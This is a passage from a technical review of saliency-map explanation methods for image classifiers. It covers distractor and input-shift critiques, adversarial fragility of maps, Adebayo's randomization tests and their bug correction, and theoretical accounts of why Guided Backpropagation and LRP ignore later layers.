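x = y · (1, 0) + ε · (1, 1)

Here y is the signal, the number the model has to recover, and ε is a random disturbance that they call the distractor. The first input is y + ε, and the second is ε alone. To recover y, the model has to subtract the second input from the first, so its weights must be (1, −1). The gradient of this model is also (1, −1), which gives both inputs the same importance, although the second does not contain y.

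Changing the distractor's direction can distort the weights further. If the direction changes from (1, 1) to (2, 1), the weights have to change to (1, −2) to cancel it. The second input's weight is then twice as large in magnitude as the first's, even though the signal is still only in the first input. The signal's direction also can't be recovered from the weights, because many directions fit them equally well. With weights (1, −1), for example, the directions (1, 0), (0, −1) and (2, 1) all produce an output of 1.

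Multiplying the weights by the inputs doesn't help. Suppose y is 0.5. If ε is 2, the inputs are 2.5 and 2, and the products are 2.5 and −2. If ε is −3, the inputs are −2.5 and −3, and the products are −2.5 and 3. The output is 0.5 both times, but changing the disturbance ε reverses the sign of both products. Kindermans and colleagues blame this effect for the noisy look of LRP maps made with the z-rule. PatternAttribution avoids it by estimating the pattern from data, which here gives (1, 0). Multiplying this pattern by the weights and the output gives (0.5, 0).

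Whether the gradient, (1, −1), is a wrong explanation depends on what one wants explained. The model uses the second input, and setting that input to zero would change the output from y to y + ε. The gradient describes this computation exactly, and Kindermans and colleagues accept that it shows how the model extracts the signal. Their objection is stronger against DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation, because Zeiler and Fergus had promised to show which input pattern caused an activation, but on a linear model, which has no ReLUs, both methods return the gradient.

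PatternNet can err in the other direction by marking an input that the model ignores. Suppose a third input is an exact copy of the first, but has a weight of zero in the model. The copy varies with y as much as the original does, so the pattern becomes (1, 0, 1) and PatternNet marks the copy. PatternAttribution gives it zero because it multiplies the pattern by the weight. A method that learns from the data where the signal lies may describe the data better than it describes the network.

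### A constant added to every input

A network can take its pixels in different encodings. The strokes of the MNIST digits are white on black, and one can store black as 0 and white as 1, or black as −1 and white as 0. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on the first encoding and derived from it a second network for the other. If m is the constant that separates the two encodings, it is enough to change the biases of the first layer:

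b₂ = b₁ − wᵀm

The two networks have the same weights, give the same output for every digit, and are 98.3 percent accurate. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should also give the same map for both, a requirement they call input invariance.

In the linear model with weights 3 and 0.5, the input (1, 10) gives an output of 8, and the products of weight and input are 3 and 5. Shifting both inputs by −1 and adding 3.5 to the bias leaves the output at 8 but changes the products to 0 and 4.5. The first input, which had contributed more than a third of the output, now seems to contribute nothing. The gradient stays the same because the weights have not changed.

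In the MNIST experiments, the gradient, Guided Backpropagation and PatternNet produced identical maps for both networks. Gradient times input and LRP produced different maps. Integrated Gradients produced different maps with a baseline of zeros, but identical maps with a black image as the baseline. SmoothGrad behaved like whichever method it averaged.

The shift need not be the same for every pixel. Kindermans and colleagues drew a cat by hand and computed the shift that would make gradient times input return the cat for one particular digit:

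m = ŝ / (∂f/∂x) − x

where ŝ is the drawing and the division goes pixel by pixel. They limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. Gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with either baseline then showed a cat as the explanation of a digit. Only PatternAttribution, which several of the same researchers had designed, was unaffected. A person would notice a cat, they remark, but might not notice a similar distortion in a map for sound or text.

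Much of this depends on the choice of baseline. In the second encoding, zero means white, so a baseline of zeros compares the digit with a white picture instead of a black one, and a different answer is no surprise. Similarly, in the cat example, the shift turns a black picture into one with the cat in it, and using that picture as the baseline would give the original map back. Kindermans and colleagues acknowledge that normalizing the data first would protect many of the methods. The result is still a fair warning to users who apply a default baseline without knowing how the data was processed.

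Guided Backpropagation passes this test because its map depends on the weights and on which units are active, and the shift changes neither. The two networks in the test have identical weights, so the test cannot show whether a map depends on what those weights have learned.

### Small changes to the image

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, changed images too slightly for a person to notice. They searched for the change that most altered the saliency map without changing any pixel by more than a set limit or changing the label the network assigned. One version of the attack lowered the importance of the pixels that had ranked highest, another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third shifted the map toward a chosen region. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the third version moved the highlighting from the truck to a cloud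 above it.

Ghorbani and colleagues attacked the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs that the network SqueezeNet had classified correctly. Even without a deliberate attack, randomly raising or lowering each pixel by 8 intensity levels left, on average, fewer than 30 percent of the 1,000 most important pixels in the top 1,000 for each method. The deliberate attacks were far more effective, and Integrated Gradients was the most robust to them.

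Ghorbani and colleagues explain this by the curvature of the network's function. The gradient of a linear model is the same everywhere, so no change to the image can alter it. For a model S = g(wᵀx), with g a smooth curve, a small change δ alters each importance score by the fraction

wᵀδ · g″(wᵀx) / g′(wᵀx)

An attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign makes wᵀδ equal to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum grows with the number of inputs, even if the weight vector keeps the same length. If the weights are equal and the vector has length 1, the sum is 10 for 100 inputs and 100 for 10,000. Large images should therefore be easier to attack than small ones, and the maps for CIFAR-10's smaller images were more robust than those for ImageNet.

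Ghorbani and colleagues noted that the changed image is a different input and that the gradient correctly reports how the network responds near it, so the method is "doing what it is supposed to do". The network's behaviour has changed over a tiny distance. An unstable map can therefore be a faithful map of an unstable network, though a doctor who wants to know where to take a biopsy still has reason to worry. Conversely, an edge detector would pass this test easily without involving the network at all, because it would barely react to a change too small to see.

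### The two randomization tests

In a NeurIPS 2018 paper, Adebayo and colleagues varied the learned weights, which earlier critics had mostly kept fixed. Their parameter randomization test has two forms. In cascading randomization, they replaced the output layer's weights with random numbers, then those of the layer below as well, and so on down to the input. This shows how a saliency map changes as more layers are randomized. In the layer-by-layer form, they randomized a single layer and kept all the others as trained, which shows which layers the map depends on.

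The first step of the cascade already ruins the classifier, because the class scores become random mixtures of whatever the layers below detect. But those lower layers stay intact, and so does the record of which of their units are active. Mahendran and Vedaldi had done something similar when they kept the records from the forward pass and started from a random mixture of neurons. Adebayo and colleagues extended the idea down through the whole network and measured the result.

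Their main network was Inception v3, a public ImageNet classifier whose top five predictions include the correct label for 93.9 percent of the test images. They randomized it in 17 blocks, replacing all the filter weights, biases and normalization variables in each block. They also trained two smaller kinds of network. One had two convolutional layers and was trained on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes. The other had no convolutions. On MNIST, they reached accuracies of 99.2 and 98.7 percent respectively. The random weights came from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same findings.

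For the data randomization test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled all the training labels of MNIST and Fashion MNIST and trained new networks to more than 95 percent accuracy on the shuffled labels. On test images, these networks did no better than guessing. The researchers then compared the networks' saliency maps with those of normally trained networks for the same test images. They did not run this test on ImageNet.

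Both tests need a way to say how alike two maps are, and Adebayo and colleagues used four:

- Rank correlation of the signed maps. It orders the pixels of each map from the most negative to the most positive and compares the two orders.
- Rank correlation of the absolute values, which ignores whether a pixel counts for or against the class.
- SSIM, the structural similarity index, which compares small windows of the two maps and gives 1 for identical pictures.
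- The correlation between two histograms of gradients, which summarize the direction of the edges in each patch of 16 by 16 pixels.

They used the last two only for ImageNet, because both suit natural photographs better than the artificial-looking pictures in the small data sets. To find out what a low score looks like, they compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with pure noise, and all four measures came out within 0.002 of zero. This is only a partial calibration, because noise has no outlines, while two maps of the same photograph can share its outlines without sharing anything the network has learned.

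### The verdicts

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the weights did. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, whose fine detail comes entirely from its Guided Backpropagation factor. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients had mixed results. Their absolute-value maps stayed similar to the originals, but the rank correlation between the signed maps and the originals fell to zero.

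These results and the earlier shift test by Kindermans and colleagues show that whether a saliency method passes depends heavily on which test is used. A good map should stay the same in the shift test but change in the weight test.

| Method | Inputs shifted by a constant | Weights replaced by random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Same map | Map changes |
| Guided Backpropagation | Same map | Map stays similar |
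| Gradient times input | Map changes | Similar without signs, unrelated with signs |
| Integrated Gradients | Depends on the baseline | Similar without signs, unrelated with signs |
| Grad-CAM | Not tested | Map changes |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Not tested | Map stays similar |

Of the four methods given both tests, only the gradient passed both. Guided Backpropagation looked just as reliable in 2017 because its maps change little in either test, and the 2017 test required them to stay the same.

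The gradient passed the randomization tests, which seems to conflict with Mahendran and Vedaldi's earlier finding that gradient maps also hardly changed with the choice of neuron. However, they were looking at a few pictures, and two noisy maps of the same object can look alike to a person even when their pixels rank in quite different orders.

Adebayo and colleagues took an Inception v4 network trained to estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the bones, and made a Guided Backpropagation map for one X-ray. When they randomized all the network's weights and made the map again, they could not tell the two maps apart.

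### Why multiplying by the input preserves the picture

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had split results because both methods multiply a term that depends on the network by one that depends only on the image. Where the image is zero, the product is zero, whatever the network has learned. If the background of a digit is stored as zero, the map can only be nonzero on the digit. It will therefore have the digit's shape whether the network is trained, random, or has memorized shuffled labels.

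Take eight pixels, four of them empty (0) and four on the stroke of a digit (1), and multiply them by two unrelated sets of random gradients. Suppose the products are:

0, 0, 0, 0, 3, −2, −1, 4

0, 0, 0, 0, 4, 1, −3, −2

The rank correlation of these two maps is exactly 0. Without the signs, the stroke pixels become 3, 2, 1, 4 and 4, 1, 3, 2, and the rank correlation rises to 0.86. The two maps still rank the pixels within the stroke in unrelated orders, so the high score comes from the division into stroke and background, which both maps take from the image.

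Adebayo and colleagues multiplied one image by different random vectors, with no network involved, and found that the image dominated the product. The finding extends to ε-LRP and DeepLIFT, because both are equivalent to gradient times input in a ReLU network without biases. Whether a method passes because the signs are lost or fails because the outline survives depends on how one displays and reads the maps, which later critics of the tests disputed.

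A linear model shows the same thing more simply. Its gradient is its weight vector w, so if the weights are random, the gradient map is noise. Integrated Gradients multiplies the weights by the difference between image and baseline, which for random weights gives a noisy copy of the image. In deriving this, Adebayo and colleagues mistakenly write the average gradient along the path as w/2, although the gradient of a linear model is w at every point. For weights 3 and 0.5, the input (1, 10) and a baseline of zeros, their formula gives 1.5 and 2.5, which add up to 4 instead of the correct 8. The mistake doesn't affect their argument, because it halves the value of every pixel, which makes the map fainter without changing its pattern.

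### Edges from a single random layer

Multiplication by the input cannot explain the failure of Guided Backpropagation, which does not multiply by the input. Adebayo and colleagues looked for a clue in a very small network. It slides one filter of 3 by 3 weights across a grey image, applies a ReLU at every position and adds up the results. The gradient of the output at pixel (i, j) is

Σ_k Σ_l a_{i+k, j+l} w_{kl}, with k and l each running from −1 to 1

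where a is 1 for a unit that is active and 0 for one that is not. The brightness of the image appears nowhere in this formula. It matters only through the pattern of active units among the nine around the pixel, and that pattern tends to change where the image changes.

A single row of pixels is enough to see the effect. Let the row be dark, with the value 1, and then bright, with the value 5:

… 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5 …

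Dark pixels have the value 1 and bright pixels the value 5. Each unit computes twice the pixel to its left, plus its own pixel, minus the pixel to its right. This gives 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 in the dark stretch and 10 + 5 − 5 = 10 in the bright stretch, so the units there are active. Only the unit at the last dark pixel has a negative sum, 2 + 1 − 5 = −2, and is inactive. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the weights that the active units apply to it. This is 2 − 1 + 1 = 2 away from the step, and 0, 1 and 3 at the last two dark pixels and the first bright one, so the gradient map is flat except at the edge.

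If we replace the weights so that each unit adds its left neighbour only once, the gradient becomes 1 in both flat stretches and 0, 0 and 2 at the same three pixels, so the edge still appears in the same place. Some filters would miss this step. With weights of −1, 1 and 2 from left to right, for example, all the units stay active and the map is flat throughout. But a real layer has dozens of filters, and some of them will respond to most edges, trained or not.

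This example uses the plain gradient, which passed the test on Inception v3, so even a method that passes can draw edges that do not depend on training. Adebayo and colleagues found that SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation also behaved like edge detectors on this small network. For larger networks, they suggested only that a similar principle might apply when many such layers are stacked. Nie and colleagues went further in a theory of Guided Backpropagation, also from 2018, and described the method as partly reconstructing the image.

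They also multiplied an image by the output of an edge detector, which blanks out everything except the edges, and made saliency maps for the result. With Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, these looked much like the maps for the full image. The resemblance alone would prove little, because a network may well recognize objects by their edges, and a faithful map should then mark them. It counts against the methods when combined with the weight test, where the maps still showed edges even though the network, with random weights in its upper layers, could no longer recognize anything.

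### The bug and the correction

The published pictures overstated the failure of Guided Backpropagation. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) repeated the test in *When Explanations Lie* and got Guided Backpropagation maps that differed from those in the original paper. They report in a footnote that they confirmed a bug in the implementation that had kept the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical even when the cascade reached the early layers, closest to the image.

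A careful reader could have suspected an error from how Guided Backpropagation works. Its last step sends the signal through the first layer's filters, so changing those filters should change the map, however little the later layers matter. A map that stays exactly the same after every layer is randomized is therefore inconsistent with the method's design. The critique of these methods had thus passed review at a main conference track with a faulty experiment in it.

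Sixt and colleagues confirmed the central finding using different software and other networks, including VGG-16. They randomized the weights from the last layer to the first and computed maps for 200 ImageNet images. When they randomized only the last layer, which produces the class scores, the Guided Backpropagation maps did not change. They argue that a method that ignores this layer cannot explain the prediction faithfully. They found the same insensitivity in most of the other modified backpropagation methods, a result Adebayo and colleagues had not reported.

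Adebayo and colleagues posted a revised version of their paper in November 2020, with new Guided Backpropagation experiments and the same conclusions. After the correction, the abstract's statement that some saliency methods are independent of the model needs a narrower reading, because Guided Backpropagation maps do depend on the filters in the early layers, though not on the later layers. This casts the most doubt on the bone X-ray example, in which a trained network and a fully random one produced indistinguishable maps, since the second network's early filters were random too. The insensitivity to later layers is still a serious failure for anyone who wants to know why a network chose one class over another, because the network makes that choice in its later layers.

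## 2018 to 2025: why the failing methods ignore the later layers

Adebayo and colleagues could explain the edges in a Guided Backpropagation map only for a network with a single filter. Two ICML papers, from 2018 and 2020, went further. Guided Backpropagation and LRP needed different arguments because only Guided Backpropagation applies a ReLU to the backward signal.

### A picture from random weights

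Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that Guided Backpropagation returns roughly the input image, rather than noise, when the network has random weights and so has learned nothing about images. Their network has one convolutional layer, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that produces the logits. They draw all the weights independently from a normal distribution with mean zero.

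Each filter looks at small patches of the image. For a patch y, the backward pass produces

m(y) = Σ_i h(v_i) w_i, summed over the filters with w_iᵀy > 0

where w_i is filter i and v_i is the weight that connects its response at this patch to the logit. For the gradient, h(v) is simply v, and for Guided Backpropagation it is ReLU(v). The map adds up these pieces, each at its own place in the image.

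Suppose a patch has two pixels with the values (2, 1), and the four filters are (3, −1), (1, 3), (−3, 1) and (−1, −3). Only the first two respond positively, each with a value of 5. If both have v = 1, their sum is (4, 2), which is the patch itself, twice as bright. The parts of the filters that point away from the patch cancel, while the parts that point along it add up. With many random filters, this happens on average for any patch:

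E[w · 1(wᵀy > 0)] = (c/√(2π)) · y/‖y‖

Here c is the standard deviation of the weights, and 1(wᵀy > 0) is 1 for a filter that responds and 0 for one that does not. (The proof in the conference supplement left out the zeros, which doubled this average but did not change its direction.)

The class affects the picture only through the weights v_i. Guided Backpropagation drops the negative weights, and the remaining weights have the same positive average for every class, so every class gets the same picture. The gradient keeps the negative weights, which cancel the positive ones on average. In the example, setting v = 1 for the first filter and v = −1 for the second gives the gradient (2, −4), which is perpendicular to the patch. Guided Backpropagation would keep only (3, −1), which doesn't look much like the patch either, so it needs many filters to recover the patch.

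The number of filters needed depends on their size. Nie and colleagues estimate that it takes on the order of a thousand filters with 3 × 3 × 3 weights to bring the error below 0.1. In practice, 256 filters of 7 × 7 pixels produced a recognizable cat. A fully connected layer is much worse at reproducing the image, because each of its neurons takes the whole image as input. With 4,096 such neurons, the map was noise. Even 70,000 neurons and an image shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels gave a poorer picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters. Much of the maps' clean look thus comes from the small filters in image classifiers.

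DeconvNet doesn't check whether a filter responded to the patch, so it sums over all the filters, which average to zero, and its map for this network is noise. With max pooling, the image reappears. The unit with the largest value in a region is usually active, so the recorded switches mostly substitute for the missing check. The substitute is imperfect because an active unit is dropped when a neighbour has a larger value. Nie and colleagues suspect that this causes the odd textures in DeconvNet pictures.

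The proof also assumes that all patches have the same length ‖y‖. In real images the lengths vary, and because the formula divides each patch by its length, a faint patch comes out as strong as a bright one. Depth matters less, because the signal that reaches the first layer of a deep random network is still roughly random with mean zero. Both methods also recovered fine detail from a random VGG-16.

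### From random to trained networks

The proof does not cover trained weights, which are not independent and do not point evenly in all directions. Trained filters activate on some patches and not on others, so parts of the background disappear from the map. Nie and colleagues call this partial image recovery. They argue that the class does not affect which patches are selected, because every unit in the first fully connected layer would send back about the same picture. This step is an approximation, and they illustrate it with the weights of only two units.

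Their experiments on VGG-16 are better evidence. They loaded the trained convolutional layers, left the fully connected layers random, and got almost the same Guided Backpropagation map as with the fully trained network. They also compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes on 10,000 ImageNet images. The distance between the two maps was much larger for the gradient than for Guided Backpropagation or DeconvNet.

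In another experiment, they changed a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, while the other two maps hardly changed. Ghorbani and colleagues had treated such changes in a gradient map as fragility, but their attacks left the network's label the same. In this experiment the label changed, so a map that explains the label should have changed too.

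Nie and colleagues conclude that the two methods are in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. That is a little too strong for trained networks, because the trained convolutional layers do determine which image patches appear in the map. A map can therefore show something about what those layers detect, even if it cannot show why the network scored one class above another.

### A product of non-negative matrices

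Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backprop and LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 have no ReLU in their backward pass, but Sixt and colleagues found that they ignore the later layers too. All three use the z⁺-rule, which divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. For a given image, these proportions are fixed numbers, so one can collect them in a matrix Z⁺ for each layer. The whole backward pass is then a product:

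r_0 = Z⁺_1 Z⁺_2 … Z⁺_n r_n

Here r_n contains the logit of the chosen class and zero for every other class, and r_0 is the saliency map. All entries of every Z⁺ are non-negative.

Suppose the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) stand for two classes, and we multiply both repeatedly by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The cosine of the angle between the results is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they point the same way.

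| Multiplications | Starting from (1, 0) | Starting from (0, 1) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 40/41 ≈ 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 364/365 ≈ 0.997 |

Both vectors turn toward (1, 1). Each result is a sum of the matrix's columns with nonnegative weights, so its direction lies between theirs, and every further multiplication narrows the range of possible directions. Dividing the matrix by 3 would make its columns sum to 1, as they do under the z⁺-rule, without changing any angle.

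In the limit, all the columns of the product are multiples of a single vector c. Such a matrix has rank one, and one can write it as C = cγᵀ. Applied to any starting vector v, it gives

Cv = (γᵀv) c

The class can affect only the number γᵀv, which sets the map's brightness and sign. Researchers rescale maps before displaying or comparing them, which removes the differences in brightness. The sign sometimes flips when the last layer is random, so Sixt and colleagues compared each map with the original and its inverted version and reported the higher similarity.

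A rotation, by contrast, keeps vectors at the same angle to each other however often it is repeated. For example, the quarter turn with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0) sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 1) to (−1, 0), so the two vectors stay at right angles. This matrix has a negative entry, as do the weight matrices that the gradient passes through, so the theorem does not imply that gradients for different classes converge to one direction.

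Sixt and colleagues prove the convergence for any sequence of non-negative matrices that approaches a limit, provided that the limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. The last condition is necessary because the identity matrix is non-negative but leaves every vector unchanged. Convolutions come close to this exception. A 1 × 1 filter never mixes relevance from different positions, so convergence can happen only within each position. Larger filters overlap and mix positions gradually. A map from a convolutional network may therefore still shift its weight between regions when the class changes, even when the detail inside each region is fixed.

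A theorem about infinitely many layers may reveal little about a network with 16, so Sixt and colleagues simulated random matrices with the proportions of VGG-16's layers. Products of the non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast to a single direction, reaching it to within rounding error after seven multiplications. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, LRP with α = 1 produced practically the same VGG-16 map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel".

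### Why DeepLIFT escapes

DeepLIFT also keeps positive and negative relevance apart, but it lets each turn into the other. For an input above its baseline value, the positive relevance is

r⁺_l = (W⁺)ᵀ r⁺_{l+1} + (W⁻)ᵀ r⁻_{l+1}

where W⁺ and W⁻ contain the positive and the negative weights. If a relevance of 2 arrives through a weight of 3, and a relevance of −1 through a weight of −4, the input's positive relevance is 6 + 4 = 10. A positive relevance that arrives through a negative weight becomes negative in the same way.

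Sixt and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the second term, so that positive relevance met only positive weights and negative relevance only negative ones. The positive chain is then a product of non-negative matrices. So is the negative chain when its matrices are multiplied in pairs, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. The theory predicts that this version of DeepLIFT will fail, and it did, converging among the fastest of the methods tested. This is good evidence that the mixing protects DeepLIFT, since nothing else about the method had changed.

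### The experiments and the list of failures

Again using 200 images, Sixt and colleagues also tested ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet like VGG-16, and a small network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, trained on CIFAR-10. In a random-class test, they compared each method's map for the correct class with its map for a randomly chosen one. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. The methods split into the same two groups in the weight randomization test, on both VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

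They also measured the convergence directly by replacing the relevance at a late layer with two unrelated random vectors, passing both back by the method's own rule, and recording the cosine between them at every layer. Five random vectors per image gave 1,000 paths. Only DeepLIFT and LRP's z-rule avoided convergence, while the other methods reached a cosine of at least 0.99, with one partial exception. Even in the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, the median cosine for LRP with α = 1 came within a millionth of 1. In convolutional layers, they computed the cosine separately at each position, so these figures describe similarity within individual positions. The random-class test compares whole maps, so it is more direct evidence that the class makes little difference.

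| Method | Outcome | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backprop, LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 | Fail | z⁺-rule, covered by the theorem |
| LRP with α = 2 and β = −1 | Fails | Negative entries too weak to prevent convergence |
| LRP with α = 5 and β = −4 | Converges less on VGG-16, considerably on ResNet-50 | Stronger negative entries, but noisier maps |
| PatternNet | Converges | Patterns in a layer are nearly parallel |
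| PatternAttribution | Fails, more slowly | Measurements, no proof |
| Guided Backpropagation, DeconvNet, RectGrad | Fail | Filtering of the backward signal |
| DeepLIFT, LRP with the z-rule | Pass | Relevance of both signs mixes |

RectGrad, a 2019 method related to Guided Backpropagation, sets all but the largest values of the backward signal to zero. The other failing methods in the table come from six of the eleven papers published from 2013 to 2018.

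PatternNet estimates each neuron's pattern by multiplying the neuron's weight vector by the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs. It converges because this turns all the patterns in a layer toward the direction in which those inputs vary most. Sixt and colleagues point out that this may suit PatternNet's purpose, which is to recover the signal in the data. PatternAttribution multiplies the patterns by the weights, and they tried but failed to prove that it converges too. Their case against it is based on measurements with a single set of patterns.

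The z-rule passes because it is equivalent to gradient times input in ordinary ReLU networks. Bach and colleagues used only this rule in their pixel-flipping test, so users could easily take the good result as support for the αβ-rule, which fails at its usual settings.

Sixt and colleagues suggest three reasons why few people had noticed the problem. Without a correct map for comparison, it is easy to blame the network for an odd explanation. Most pictures in standard image collections show only one object, so nobody sees that the map for a second object would look the same. And in some applications the defect does little harm. For example, other researchers had used LRP with α = 1 to find signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local, low-level features may be enough to predict the disease.

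Another problem is that the failing methods mostly mark outlines. Sixt and colleagues cite an experiment in which image classifiers relied more on texture than on shape and mistook a cat with an elephant's skin for an elephant. A map that traces the cat's outline would not show the texture such a classifier had used.

### Repairs that kept the rule

Several groups had noticed before 2020 that the output of these methods hardly changes with the class, and they proposed repairs. Sixt and colleagues examined three of these repairs and found that the convergence remained in all three.

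One repair, called LRP-CMP, uses the z-rule for the fully connected layers and the αβ-rule for the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, its maps change when the weights are randomized. But the relevance begins to converge as soon as it enters the convolutional layers, so the last layers can brighten or dim a region but can't change the detail inside it. ResNet-50 has only one fully connected layer, and its last convolutional layers work on a grid of 7 × 7 positions. A few 3 × 3 filters soon mix all of these positions, and the maps converge across the whole image.

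Contrastive LRP makes one map for the chosen class and another for all the remaining classes, and subtracts the second from the first. In the example with the 2 × 2 matrix, the results after three multiplications were (14, 13) and (13, 14), and their difference is (1, −1). The direction of this difference depends on the class, but the difference is small because the two vectors are nearly identical. The inventors of contrastive LRP had blamed missing ReLU masks and pooling switches for the weak response to the class. Sixt and colleagues reject that diagnosis, because the convergence comes from the signs of the matrix entries.

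Contrastive Excitation Backprop introduces negative entries only in the last layer. Sixt and colleagues agree that it responds better to the class, but expect the effect to vanish in a network with more fully connected layers. Its good results in the Pointing Game still stand, since a map's strongest point can fall on the right object even when its finer detail comes from the early layers.

### Alignment with the input

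The matrix theorem does not cover Guided Backpropagation or RectGrad, because a ReLU or a threshold in the backward pass breaks up the product of matrices. An alignment theory proposed in March 2025 groups them with LRP and Deep Taylor Decomposition because they all filter out negative values. The backward signal then passes only through the weights of active neurons and aligns more closely with the network's input at each layer.

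The four filters from the earlier example show how this can happen. Two of them, (3, −1) and (1, 3), each have a dot product of 5 with the patch (2, 1), so any mixture a(3, −1) + b(1, 3) has a dot product of 5a + 5b with it. If a and b cannot be negative, the dot product cannot be negative either, whichever class a and b were computed for. In the gradient, a or b may be negative, and with a = 1 and b = −1 the dot product is 0.

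Alignment explains why different methods produce similar maps and why people find these maps easy to read, because it pulls all of them toward the same image. This explanation doesn't require random weights or infinitely many layers. But a positive dot product only means that the angle is below 90 degrees, and the filter (3, −1) alone is still at 45 degrees to the patch. A map gets close to the image only if the parts of the filters that point elsewhere cancel, which happens on average with random filters but may not with trained ones. A bias can also activate a neuron whose weights point away from its input, and LRP with α = 2 filters only partly because it passes on some negative relevance.

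Proponents of this theory say the maps show the input information that the network uses for its decision, a more favourable reading than that of Nie and colleagues. It seems safer to say that the maps show what the early layers let through, because an active neuron may favour another class or make no difference to the outcome. Guided Backpropagation also recovers nearly the whole image in a random VGG-16, which has learned nothing on which to base a decision.

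### A bound on the size of relevance

Alexander Binder, a co-author of the original LRP paper, later offered a different explanation for why LRP reacts so little to random weights. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) derives limits on how large relevance values can become. The limit for the gradient grows with the size of the weights in every layer, but the limit for the αβ-rule does not, because the rule divides each contribution by a sum of contributions. Doubling all the weights in a layer doubles both the numerator and the denominator. Binder and colleagues regard this as robustness and say it explains the low sensitivity in the randomization test.

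The limit on total relevance probably explains only part of why the failing methods ignore the later layers. When α = 1 and the relevance at the output is 1, the total relevance of all pixels must lie between 0 and 1. Like the consistency requirement of Montavon and colleagues, this limit does not determine the pattern of the map, which is what the randomization test compares. The limit is also very loose for α = 2, where the permitted range in a 16-layer network is 3 · 4¹⁵, or about 3.2 billion.

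Experiments by Binder and colleagues also suggest that LRP's advantage in stability comes mostly from the scale of its maps. The researchers randomly varied the colours and brightness of 1,000 ImageNet images, averaged the maps over two separate sets of 25 variants, and measured how far the two averages differed. On ResNet-50, the typical difference was about 1,247 times as large for the squared gradient as for LRP with α = 1. After the averaged maps were rescaled to the same length, it was only 2.1 times as large. For α = 2, the ratio fell from 193 to 0.9, so LRP was then slightly less stable than the squared gradient.

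## 2018 to 2024: objections to the randomization tests and attempts to repair them

The first objection to the randomization tests came before the NeurIPS paper that made them widely known. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) presented an early version of that paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, at an ICLR workshop, and two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients replied that June. Over the next six years, other critics questioned the choice of images, the similarity measures and the order in which the test randomizes the layers. They doubted that the tests measured well how much a saliency map depends on the network's weights, though none disputed that it should depend on them.

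### Signs and black pixels

In Adebayo and colleagues' workshop paper, Integrated Gradients maps of MNIST digits kept a rank correlation of nearly 1 with the original maps as the model's weights were randomized. In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) attributed this to two choices in the analysis. Adebayo and colleagues had taken the absolute values of the importance scores, and they had included pixels whose score could only be zero. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline always gives black pixels a score of zero, and nearly 80 percent of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black.

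Shared zeros push a rank correlation up. If a fraction p of the pixels is zero in both maps, and the other values are positive and unrelated, the correlation comes to about

3p / (3p + (1 − p)²)

This is 0.86 for p = 0.5 and 0.98 for p = 0.8. Sundararajan and Taly showed the same effect by simulation, using pairs of random vectors with one entry for each pixel in an MNIST image.

They then repeated the test on 50 digits and counted only the pixels that were not black. The correlation dropped sharply as soon as the output layer was randomized, but levelled off at about 0.4. The remaining correlation comes from the image, because bright pixels tend to get larger products than faint ones whatever the gradient. Two products of the same digit with unrelated random vectors had an average correlation of 0.42. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs and counted all the pixels, the correlation fell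 to zero.

They also drew positive and negative importance in separate colour channels. Parts of an 8 then flipped from positive to negative as the weights changed, and strokes that were marked whole in the trained network's map broke into pieces. The sum of the attribution scores also approached zero. The completeness axiom requires this, because a network with random weights gives hardly a higher output for the digit than for a black image. The usual display hides this change because it stretches every map to the full range of brightness.

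In the NeurIPS paper, Adebayo and colleagues responded by reporting results both with and without signs, which is why the verdict on Integrated Gradients is split. That seems the right outcome, because the outline in an unsigned map comes from the image. Sundararajan and Taly accept that people look at the pictures rather than the numbers, and they did not claim to have shown that the method is trustworthy. Their own figure of 0.4 also means that an unsigned map still depends partly on the image alone, even without the black pixels. They examined only Integrated Gradients on MNIST, and their point about black pixels does not apply to Guided Backpropagation, which does not multiply by the input.

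### Images and text

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured how much of the problem comes from this multiplication. They randomized an Inception network layer by layer from the output down and compared Integrated Gradients maps with the multiplier ("global") and without it ("local"). The local maps looked random from the third step on, and their SSIM with the original was about half that of the global maps, which kept the outlines of the image.

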